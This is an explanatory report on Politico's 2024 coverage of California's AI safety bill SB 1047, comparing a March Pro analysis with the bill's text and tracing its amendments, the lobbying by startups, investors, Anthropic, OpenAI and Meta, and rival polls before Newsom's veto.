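# Politico's reporting on California's AI safety bill SB 1047, February to September 2024

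## What the bill proposed and what Politico published about it

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions against those risks. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, and its full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Congress had passed no comparable law, so a California statute might have set the pattern for other states. Politico, an American news organisation that specialises in politics and policy, covered the bill from its introduction in February 2024 to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto that September.

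Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, and the Assembly, the lower house, passed an amended version 48–16 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the changes 30–9 on 29 August, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, lists ten amended versions between introduction and final passage, so an accurate article from March could be out of date by August.

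### Politico's products and owner

Politico gives away some of its California reporting and sells the rest. California Playbook is a free morning newsletter of short items about who is doing what in Sacramento, the state capital. In a staff memo published by Talking Biz News, Politico's editors said California Playbook began in 2015 and called Playbook their flagship franchise. *Politico adds two to its California team* (Ahmed, 2023) reproduces another internal memo, which describes the California audience as policy and political professionals.

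Politico Pro is a subscription service for people who follow legislation for work. Its sales brochure, *Your key into the Golden State*, offers subscribers detailed explanations of important bills, called Pro Analysis. When the California edition started in 2019, prices began in the mid-four figures, according to MediaPost's *'Politico' Expands California Coverage, Adds Sacramento Outpost*. A wrong deadline matters more in a Pro analysis than in a newsletter item, because the analysis has to explain a bill's requirements to lobbyists and company lawyers section by section, while a newsletter item can cover just one letter or quarrel.

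Politico belongs to Axel Springer, a German media company that had a licensing agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, while the legislature was considering SB 1047. Confino (2023), in *Sam Altman's OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer*, reported the agreement on 13 December 2023, eight weeks before Wiener introduced the bill. OpenAI would pay to train its models on Axel Springer's journalism and to use it in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Axel Springer partnership*, names Politico among the brands included. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI inks content licensing deal with Axel Springer* (2023) cites a description of the deal as a multiyear partnership and adds that it was not exclusive. The Financial Times valued it at tens of millions of euros a year, according to The Decoder's *Axel Springer and OpenAI license agreement is worth tens of millions* (2023). OpenAI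 was one of the few companies likely to train models large enough for the bill to apply. None of these accounts concerns SB 1047 or is evidence that the agreement affected Politico's coverage.

### The articles

Eight Politico items on the bill, or on the debate around it, are identifiable:

- 12 February: "A brewing battle over AI", by Lara Korte, in California Playbook. Later accounts of the bill cite it for the names of the groups behind the proposal.
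- 14 March: a Pro Bill Analysis by Eric He (2024), *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*.
- 2 May: "The AI Safety Fog of War", in Digital Future Daily, Politico's technology newsletter. Others cite it in connection with Alliance for the Future, a group that opposed the bill.
- 6 May: "Exclusive poll: Americans favor AI data regulation", by Derek Robertson, also in Digital Future Daily. Others cite it for background on the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation and later polled Californians about SB 1047.
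- 21 June: "'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento", in California Playbook, which others cite on the opposition of Y Combinator, an investor in startups.
- 26 June: "Big Tech and the little guy", by Korte, in California Playbook, which others cite for the position of Meta, the owner of Facebook.
- 17 September: "Act natural", by Korte and Dustin Gardiner, in California Playbook, which others cite for the support of the actors Mark Ruffalo, Sean Astin and Rosie Perez.
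- After the veto: an article by Jeremy White and Lara Korte on Newsom's decision.

The list is partial. Eric He's article ends with a link to a Politico Pro page of the service's news stories on SB 1047, so subscribers probably had more to read. Eric He posted the full text of the March analysis in an online portfolio, and the detailed account below comes from that copy. The dates and subjects of the other seven items come from works that cite them, not from the articles themselves.

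Korte is credited on at least five of the eight, including as a contributor to the March analysis. In that analysis, Eric He linked to the February newsletter as the source for two facts: Wiener had told Politico that he hoped to work with the industry on the bill, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had condemned the proposal almost at once.

### Eric He's analysis of the bill

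Most of Eric He's March article summarises the bill, and two official documents can be used to check that summary. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) is the bill as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, which is the version the article describes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) is a 38-page analysis that committee staff wrote for a hearing on 2 April. It covers a version of the bill dated 20 March, six days after the article came out, so a difference between the article and the analysis counts against the article only where the February text already had the provision that the analysis describes.

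The bill applied to "covered models". Eric He explained that these were models trained using more than 10^26 operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs. According to the article, probably no such model existed yet, though developers could build one within a year. Wiener told the committee that the largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

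A model could also qualify by performing as well as one of that size, but the article described this provision slightly inaccurately. It described models below the 10^26 threshold with similar general capability. The February text instead refers to models that fall short on a specific benchmark (a standard performance test) but are otherwise about as capable. The committee's staff also found the definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

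The bill also required companies that operated large computing clusters to record who a customer was and what the work was for if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The rule applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At its theoretical maximum speed, the smallest such cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

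The purpose of all this was to prevent what the bill called critical harms. Eric He listed them correctly in outline:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from criminal activity;
- other threats of comparable severity.

The article describes the third harm too broadly because it leaves out the requirement that the model act autonomously. In the February text, this harm covers only a model that acts autonomously and in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. A model has a "hazardous capability" if it could enable one of these harms and the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model.

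The main obligation was the "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, or something close to one, with a margin for safety and allowing for later changes to the model. If it could, it sent the state a certificate and avoided most of the other duties. Otherwise, it could still train the model in most cases, but first had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests that outsiders could repeat. After training, the developer tested the model and considered the question again. If it still could not rule out a hazardous capability, it could release the model with safeguards, and a senior officer had to certify compliance every year.

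On one disputed point, the article was more accurate than the bill's opponents. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill created a catch-22 because a developer had to train a model in order to test it, but could not train it before declaring it safe. The committee's staff replied that a developer only had to determine *whether* it could make the declaration, and that most developers probably could not make it before training. Eric He had described the duty the same way two weeks earlier.

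Elsewhere the article made the bill sound stricter than it was. According to the article, a developer could not make a model public if the risk of a hazardous capability remained. The February text prohibited release only if there was still an *unreasonable* risk that somebody could use such a capability to cause a critical harm, so a developer that could not rule out the capability could often still release its model.

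The clearest error concerns the deadline for reporting safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a failure of the controls on a dangerous capability. Eric He wrote that developers would have to report incidents within four days. The February text gave developers 72 hours from learning of an incident. The committee's analysis and DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), the law firm's summary of the introduced bill from 20 February, give the same figure, so amendments cannot explain the difference.

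The fines need a similar correction. The article gave them as 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for each later one. Both percentages are right, but the State of California's text has "not exceeding" in front of each. If C is the total development cost and L is the labour cost within it, the limits were:

- first violation: at most 0.10 × (C − L)
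- any subsequent violation: at most 0.30 × (C − L)

Wiener told the committee that the largest models then cost more than $100 million. For a model that cost $100 million, none of it for labour, the limits on fines would be $10 million and $30 million. If salaries made up a fifth of the cost, the limits would fall to $8 million and $24 million. A subscriber who relied on the article would have thought these sums were the fines, when they were the most a court could impose. The $100 million is only an illustration, since the February bill had no cost threshold; legislators added one later.

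The article does not mention perjury. The February text required a developer that made a positive safety determination before training to certify its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false statement would be a crime. The committee's staff included the perjury provision in their summary. It arguably mattered more to a company's lawyers than the exact reporting deadline, and it became contentious before legislators removed it in August.

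Eric He's reporting was more reliable on the institutions the bill would have created. The Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology, would have reviewed developers' certificates, issued safety standards, published anonymised incident reports and advised the attorney general, who alone could sue under the act. Fees from developers would have funded this work. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research on the safe use of large models and for wider access to computing power. Eric He correctly reported that CalCompute depended on money in a future state budget and that the state could accept private donations for it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, warned the committee that these donations would probably come from the companies the state was trying to regulate.

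The article also says that the bill "broadly mirrors" President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Both used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the duties they imposed were less alike. The order made companies report on their largest models to the federal government, while Wiener's bill added shutdown requirements, certificates and fines. Committee staff pointed out that leading developers had already promised the White House to do some of the same things voluntarily, such as testing models before release.

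### Whom the reporter quoted, and what he expected

Eric He gave supporters most of the space. Besides Wiener, he quoted a representative of each of the bill's three sponsors. In California, sponsors are outside groups that propose or help draft a bill and campaign for it. Nathan Calvin spoke for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risks from AI. Teri Olle of Economic Security California argued that CalCompute would let startups develop models without a technology giant's approval. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a coalition of high school and college students, said young people had a "convincing moral high ground" on the subject.

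According to the article, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the most influence on the regulations, Economic Security California worked mainly on CalCompute, and Encode Justice lobbied. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a sympathetic blog post, also credits the three sponsors with many of the bill's details. The sponsors had also discussed election interference and a right for individuals to sue, but the final proposal left both out and focused on the most serious harms.

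Only one of the people quoted opposed the bill outright. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, whose funders included Amazon and Apple, said the bill's "differential treatment" would unfairly burden startups. The article does not explain this claim, which the group set out in a letter to the committee. The bill exempted "derivative" models, those built from an existing model, so a newcomer training its own large model would face duties that a company adapting an incumbent's model would not. Wiener answered that only a handful of developers could afford to train a covered model, and that the great majority of startups would have no new duties.

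Julie Rubash, the chief privacy officer of the software company Sourcepoint, thought companies might want to help lawmakers write workable rules, and favoured acting before a catastrophe. Dylan Hoffman of TechNet, a trade group whose members included Meta and Google, said only that the group looked forward to reviewing the legislation and working with Wiener.

Eric He predicted that Wiener would meet resistance from technology groups with "deep pockets" and lobbyists already at work in Sacramento. Of more than a dozen AI bills that year, he thought this one could cause the most friction. He also suggested that regulating only models that did not yet exist might soften the opposition. The predicted resistance soon appeared, and by the April hearing the Senate Judiciary Committee listed nine organisations as opponents, including TechNet. There was less sign of softening. The Chamber of Commerce's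 coalition attacked the size threshold itself, arguing that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. The committee still approved the bill 9–0.

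## How the bill was amended, and how the changes were reported

Near the end of his March analysis, Eric He noted that talks with industry could lead to amendments. By late August, legislators had changed the bill so much that his article no longer described it. They had removed both the state office the article explained and the safety determination at its centre. No Politico article whose contents are known describes any of the individual amendments. The only trace of them at Politico is a letter from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. When Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom in August, it linked to this earlier letter at a Politico Pro address, so the service had at least posted a copy. Evidence of the changes comes from the legislature, one of the bill's sponsors, Anthropic and other news outlets.

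### From the Senate to the Assembly

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 2 April on condition that Wiener amend it. Committee staff recorded one specific promise, to delete the words "in 2024", which an earlier redraft had mistakenly left in the definition of a covered model. Wiener also agreed to clarify which models would count and what safety guidance developers had to follow. The staff suggested outside audits, which the Future of Life Institute had asked for, and these were added to the bill in June.

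In the April text, legislators changed "require" to "authorize", which made it optional for developers to consider a positive safety determination before training. A developer could then skip this step and take on the full set of safety duties. It is unclear who asked for the change, but it partly addressed the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about a catch-22. After the April hearing, CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news site, still told members that developers would have to make the determination before training, a reading that the committee's staff had rejected.

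The Senate Governmental Organization Committee passed the bill 11–0 on 23 April, and Wiener amended it again a week later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). By 5 June the bill also had a cost threshold, so it covered a model only if the model used more than 10^26 operations *and* that computing power would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The February provision for models of comparable performance was gone. The cost test reduced the number of developers the bill covered without changing their duties. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, a policy tracker's summary, describes the June amendments as focusing the bill on very large models.

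### The Assembly committees in June and July

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill 8–0 on 18 June and rewrote much of it. By then the positive safety determination had become a "limited duty exemption" for developers that could give "reasonable assurance" that their model had no hazardous capability. The Chamber of Commerce repeated that nobody could know this before training. The committee's staff agreed that the timing was confusing but also thought it made little sense to exempt some of the largest models, so the committee removed the exemption. The Chamber's complaint thus led to a stricter bill, which required every developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol before training and assess the model's risks before release.

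By contrast, amendments narrowed the shutdown duty. In the February version, a "full shutdown" meant stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in a person's custody or control. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's machines, and the Chamber made the same argument. The committee limited the duty to training, the model itself and the derivatives that the developer controlled. The final text limited it further, to models the developer controlled.

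The committee also closed two gaps. Derivative models had been exempt from most duties, and the staff noticed that a developer could copy its own model onto new hardware and claim the exemption for the copy. Under another clause, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The staff thought this might only require them to try not to release it, so the committee replaced it with a plain prohibition. The committee also made outside audits mandatory from 2028.

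Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, raised the question of who should be responsible for the result. Under the committee's text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became its developer, and the original developer stayed responsible below that threshold. The staff doubted that this was workable, citing a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, for the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, and guidance from OpenAI that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour. That is one part in 65 million of the training text, whereas the bill's threshold was nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee therefore let the Frontier Model Division revise the computing thresholds from 2027, though not the $100 million test, and created a five-member Board of Frontier Models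 to supervise the Division.

The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9–1 on 2 July, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), and legislators amended the text the next day. The privacy committee had left enforcement and whistleblowing for the Judiciary stage. In June the bill protected a developer's employees who reported violations to the attorney general. By late July it also covered contractors and subcontractors and gave the state's labor commissioner a role. These additions probably date from the Judiciary stage, since Wiener told an Assembly hearing that he was refining the whistleblower terms with that committee, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. An article on LAist, a Los Angeles news site, attributes the wider protection to the privacy committee's recommendation. The privacy committee's analysis had begun with an open letter in which current and former OpenAI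 employees asked for more freedom to warn the public.

### Anthropic's July letter

On 23 July Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee to consider the bill before it reached the full Assembly. The company did not support the bill as it stood. It promised support if legislators made all its proposed changes, and said it "may or may not" support a bill that contained only some of them.

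Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the duty to have a safety and security protocol and to be honest about it. It objected to letting the state set standards for the protocol and sue over them before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's own policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product had exposed many ambiguities, so a state agency with no experience building such models might require the wrong precautions. Anthropic preferred to let companies write their own protocols and to make them share liability if a poor protocol led to a catastrophe. It argued that developers have a duty to try to prevent destructive uses because they can train a model to refuse them, even though nobody holds a laptop maker responsible for a terrorist's use of a laptop.

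### The August amendments

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. The fullest account of the changes is Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. Comparing it with Anthropic's two letters and the final text shows what happened to the company's main requests.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in August |
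|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Count the quality of a protocol in judging "reasonable care" | Met |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Met |
| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the Division | Largely met; developers also had to send them to the attorney general |
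| Stop requiring full details of tests before training | Largely met; developers had to record specific tests before release |
| Confine enforcement before harm to a missing protocol, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly met; fines required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions remained |
| Set a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever was greater | Partly met, with a $10 million test |
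| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly met; contractors could use the developer's reporting process |
| Remove the customer checks for computing clusters | Not met |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report incidents | Not met |
| Exclude authorised military uses and drop the catch-all category of harm | Not met |

Wiener acknowledged Anthropic's influence in a statement quoted in the TechCrunch article *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024). He said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. The August amendments also fulfilled two promises he had made to the privacy committee in June, to rework enforcement and to move CalCompute, the public computing cluster, into the state's university system.

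In August, legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and enlarged the Board above it, which had been in the bill since June, from five members to nine. They gave the existing Government Operations Agency the work of updating thresholds, issuing guidance and regulating auditors, though the agency's regulations needed the Board's approval. Several summaries suggest that a board replaced the Division, which is only roughly right because the Board was already in the bill.

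The perjury clause had caused more argument than its reach may have justified. The State of California's summary of the February bill stated that it would expand the scope of the crime of perjury, which gave opponents a basis for warning of criminal liability. But according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a developer who made a good-faith error in a safety determination would still count as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the rules. When Wiener announced the clause's removal, he said opponents had misrepresented it. Anthropic said the bill did not need it. Calvin wrote that the amended bill created no new criminal liability, and that the new "statements of compliance" followed existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies.

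The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" affected every major duty. Assurance suggests that the developer must be able to vouch for a result, and a court might have found that a careful developer still could not do so. Reasonable care requires the developer to act as a reasonable person would in its position. Calvin called this the most common standard in existing liability law. The Senate committee's staff had pointed out in April that California holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, so on this point the amended bill added less to existing law than the earlier versions did.

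The limit on the attorney general was also narrower than it sounds. The spring version already allowed a court to order a model deleted only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but it set no such condition on fines. In August legislators extended the condition to fines, so a developer that skipped its tests without causing harm or imminent risk could face an injunction but no fine.

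### One model under two texts

Suppose that a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and that the computing power costs $80 million at market prices.

- **February:** 2 × 10^26 is more than 10^26, so the bill applies, whatever the cost.
- **August:** 2 × 10^26 is more than 10^26, but $80 million is less than $100 million, so the bill does not apply.

Under the August text, the company would therefore have none of the safety duties it would have had under the February text. The August amendments did not cause this change, because the cost test was already in the bill by 5 June.

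The August text measured cost by the average market price at the start of training, not by what the company paid. A company that paid $80 million for computing power worth $110 million on the market would still be covered. If 2 × 10^26 operations cost $80 million at market prices, $100 million buys 2.5 × 10^26, so the practical threshold is two and a half times the nominal one. It rises further as computing gets cheaper. The privacy committee's staff foresaw this and wrote that the legislature might have to change the cost test if models trained with 10^26 operations became both cheap and dangerous.

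The $10 million test for fine-tuning also depends on computing prices. At the example's price, fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations costs $12 million and makes the company doing it a developer. If prices fell by a fifth, the same work would cost $9.6 million and create no duties for that company.

### Anthropic's August letter

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill was "substantially improved" and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this. Anthropic placed the new version about halfway between the original bill and the one the company had proposed. Amodei set out the bill's pros and cons but did not ask the governor to sign it.

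The first benefit Amodei listed was the duty to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. Some companies had no protocol, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. He also expected the link between a protocol's quality and legal liability to encourage better protocols and more safety research.

His doubts concerned the enforcement powers that remained. The Government Operations Agency's guidance on protocols was not binding, but its rules for auditors were, and auditors had to check compliance with the whole bill, including the loosely worded duty of reasonable care. Anthropic thought this would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm occurred, but found the wording ambiguous. The attorney general could also still seek an injunction over any part of the bill before harm occurred. A year later, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next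 AI bill, it criticized SB 1047 more harshly, saying "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" it.

### Weakening or repair

TechCrunch reported in its headline that California had weakened the bill, which was accurate about enforcement. The amendments removed a dedicated regulator and the state's power to fine a developer for neglecting precautions even if no harm had yet occurred. That power mattered in a bill about catastrophes, because a fine imposed afterwards does nothing for the victims and may be trivial compared with $500 million of damage.

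Wiener and the sponsors said the same changes fixed problems in the bill. In Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said the amendments addressed industry's core concerns without granting every request. Some provisions became stronger. The amended bill required developers to publish redacted copies of their protocols and audit reports, which earlier versions had sent only to the Division. Auditors who knowingly misreported their findings could face penalties, and the final text required yearly audits from 2026, two years earlier than the June version. Compared with the February bill, the August version would have made more information about developers' precautions public but given the state less power to punish poor precautions before any harm occurred.

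House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that the amended bill was clearer and more flexible, but still had "substantial problems" in its basic design.

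## Who lobbied on the bill, and what Politico reported about them

Campaign groups, companies and investors had argued over the bill since February, and the House Democrats later joined them. Politico's California newsletter made public a letter from startups in June and an industry poll in August. Other outlets reported the best-known hiring of a lobbyist.

### The bill's supporters

Supporters mainly argued that the bill would require the leading companies to do what they had already promised the White House. Wiener said the bill would turn those promises into law, so that a company could not drop them when its leaders or competitors changed. A senior safety researcher at one of these companies told The American Prospect that voluntary rules work until companies get close to human-level AI, when competition takes over. Garrison Lovely, the freelance journalist who wrote that article, wrote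 several of the fullest accounts of the lobbying and plainly sided with the bill.

The bill's sponsors stressed different concerns. Teri Olle of Economic Security California talked about corporate power and said the public did not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, responded to campaigners who thought that talk of catastrophe distracted from harms AI was already causing. She called this a "false choice" in an interview quoted in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, from Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, owned shares in an AI company while his group campaigned for the bill. He gave away about $20 million of equity after online critics called it a conflict of interest, according to Astral Codex Ten.

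Employees of the companies the bill would regulate also supported it. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely counted more than a hundred supporters among researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. On 23 August, two days after OpenAI announced its opposition, some of its former employees wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. They warned in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that AI companies might build systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks or of helping create biological weapons.

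These employees had a direct interest in the bill's whistleblower protections. The Markup (2024) explained that existing law mostly protected workers who reported violations of state law. The bill would also protect workers who reported a model capable of causing critical harm, even if no one had broken a law. OpenAI answered that its policy already protected employees' right to raise concerns.

Support for the bill widened as it reached Newsom. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, endorsed it two days before the Assembly vote. By mid-September, more than 100 organisations and companies had endorsed it, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the software company Notion, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Later works cite a September item in Politico's California Playbook for the support of three Hollywood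 actors, but those citations don't show whether Politico reported it first.

### Y Combinator's letter

Politico has a stronger claim to have broken the story of Y Combinator's letter. Its newsletter ran an item on "Little Tech" on 21 June. Three days later, Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) quoted at length from a letter "shared by Politico" and credited Politico with the count of roughly 140 startup signatories. Silicon Republic did not call the letter an exclusive, but it probably would not have credited Politico if the letter had already been circulating widely.

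The signatories welcomed the June amendments but said their core concerns remained. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* groups those concerns under four headings.

- **Liability:** People who misuse a model should answer for the harm, and its developers should not. Developers cannot predict every use of a model, so liability would discourage research. Because of the perjury clause, they could also go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".
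- **The threshold:** A fixed amount of computing power would become arbitrary as the technology changed. Companies outside California would escape the burden, which gave developers a reason to leave.
- **The "kill switch":** The shutdown requirement could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development".
- **Vagueness:** Judges could interpret the bill's terms however they liked, and might apply them to Google's search algorithm or to social media recommendations.

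Wiener replied to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) on 1 July in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He called the claim about jail "categorically false". Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so a developer who wrongly predicted how a model would behave would not have committed it. Wiener was right, and the claim was the most misleading one in the startups' letter.

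He also had the stronger argument about companies leaving California. The bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, so a company could avoid it only by giving up the Californian market. On open source, he said the bill had never required developers to shut down models that had left their control, and that the latest amendments made this "crystal clear". On search engines, he pointed to the bill's computing and cost thresholds.

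Wiener overstated his case on liability when he told the startups that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties *and* a catastrophe followed. Until the August amendments, the state could also seek fines where no harm had occurred. His stronger point was that anyone injured by an AI model could already sue its developer, large or small, and that the bill did not change this.

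Wiener's assurance that the bill did not cover startups was mostly right, because few startups could spend $100 million on training a model. But under the June text, a company also became a developer if it used enough computing power to fine-tune a covered model, which could cost far less than $100 million. Wiener mentioned this rule elsewhere in the same letter.

He also complained that neither firm had suggested improvements, although Y Combinator was among the first groups he had consulted in 2023. The American Prospect reported that Y Combinator then hired a Sacramento lobbyist with close ties to Newsom, its first formal lobbying in California. Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator’s Lowe Fights for ‘Little Tech’ After Google Battle* (2024) reports that Y Combinator's head of public policy, Luther Lowe, organized a pressure campaign in the state from Washington.

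### Andreessen Horowitz

a16z, the second firm Wiener addressed, ran the loudest campaign against the bill. The campaign began publicly on 6 June with a podcast by two of the firm's staff, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), in which they noted that the bill had attracted little attention until the Senate passed it. An opposition website and an open letter followed. By July, Wiener was comparing the quarrel to the gang war in *West Side Story*. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he told Fortune (2024).

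The firm argued that the bill would hurt competition. In an interview that a16z published, Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, called it a "regressive tax on AI innovation" because large companies had the lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions, while startups, academics and open-source researchers did not. Midha called this "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Midha said the state should instead regulate particular high-risk uses of AI and the people who misuse it.

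Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which weakens this argument. Obsolete suggests they did so because, while a licensing system might protect established companies from competitors, no company wants more liability. a16z was also not a neutral spokesman for small companies. It had invested in OpenAI, as had Y Combinator, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

Lovely's article disputes several of a16z's factual claims. The firm said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly" be used for a hazardous purpose, but the bill at the time required reasonable assurance and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The firm also suggested that the bill was drafted without AI researchers, but Hendrycks, an AI researcher, worked on it. Lovely acknowledges that critics such as Timothy Lee and Dean Ball had argued against the bill in good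 faith.

On 2 August, a16z (2024) replied to Wiener's letter. The firm accepted that he meant to protect Californians but said the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in AI.

By then the bill looked likely to pass, so persuading Newsom mattered more than persuading legislators. a16z hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to the governor, to press for a veto. Kinney was well known in California because Newsom had broken the state's Covid rules by attending his birthday party at the French Laundry, an expensive restaurant. The American Prospect credits the news of his hiring to Fast Company, a business magazine, rather than to Politico.

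After the veto, Martin Casado, one of a16z's most outspoken partners, told Fortune in December 2024 that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said.

### Meta, OpenAI and the trade groups

Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, set out the company's objections in a five-page letter to Wiener. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, it was the first time Meta had publicly attacked a state's attempt to regulate AI. Sherman argued that the bill would make developers meet "standards that don't exist", because industry and government were still working out how to test models for safety. He also called the obligations on open-source developers unrealistic, which mattered to Meta because it releases its own models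 for others to download. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source releases, and that some in the industry opposed any regulation.

That reply did not address Sherman's point about testing. Anthropic made a similar point in July, and the August amendments partly addressed it.

OpenAI waited until 21 August, after those amendments, to object to the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports his argument that only a clear federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over China. Wiener answered the same day that Kwon had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" in the letter. He said he would prefer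 a strong federal law but did not expect one, because Congress had done little to regulate technology for decades.

OpenAI sent Kwon's letter to journalists, so it was not much of a scoop for any outlet. *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* says that PYMNTS received a copy by email.

Trade groups had opposed the bill for much longer. Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote in April that the bill's different treatment of new and derivative models "cannot be rationalized". The National Venture Capital Association wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August (NVCA, 2024) and asked Newsom for a veto on 12 September. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work. It also said that nearly a third of small businesses in California already used AI, though the bill would not have covered a business just for using a model.

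Eight organisations sent Newsom a joint letter on 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* lists the signatories, including the Bay Area Council, a business association, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They called the harms the bill aimed to prevent theoretical. The text published by NetChoice (2024), another signatory, also contains a more practical objection. The bill's cost test relied on "average market prices", which were hard to determine because cloud companies negotiate discounts and special terms with large customers. This was a fair criticism of the drafting, but the problem affected only developers close to the threshold, who were already spending tens of millions of dollars on a single model.

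### Three polls and their questions

Both sides used polls to tell Newsom what voters thought. In May, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). In August, the California Chamber of Commerce commissioned its own poll, which the polling firm Bold Decision reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). In September, the polling company YouGov surveyed voters nationwide for Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

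| Commissioned by | Dates | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters in California | 77% | Not given |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters in California | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% | 12% |

Differences in the polls' questions can explain the gap of about 50 points, which is too large to be sampling error because each poll had a margin of error of between 3 and 4 points.

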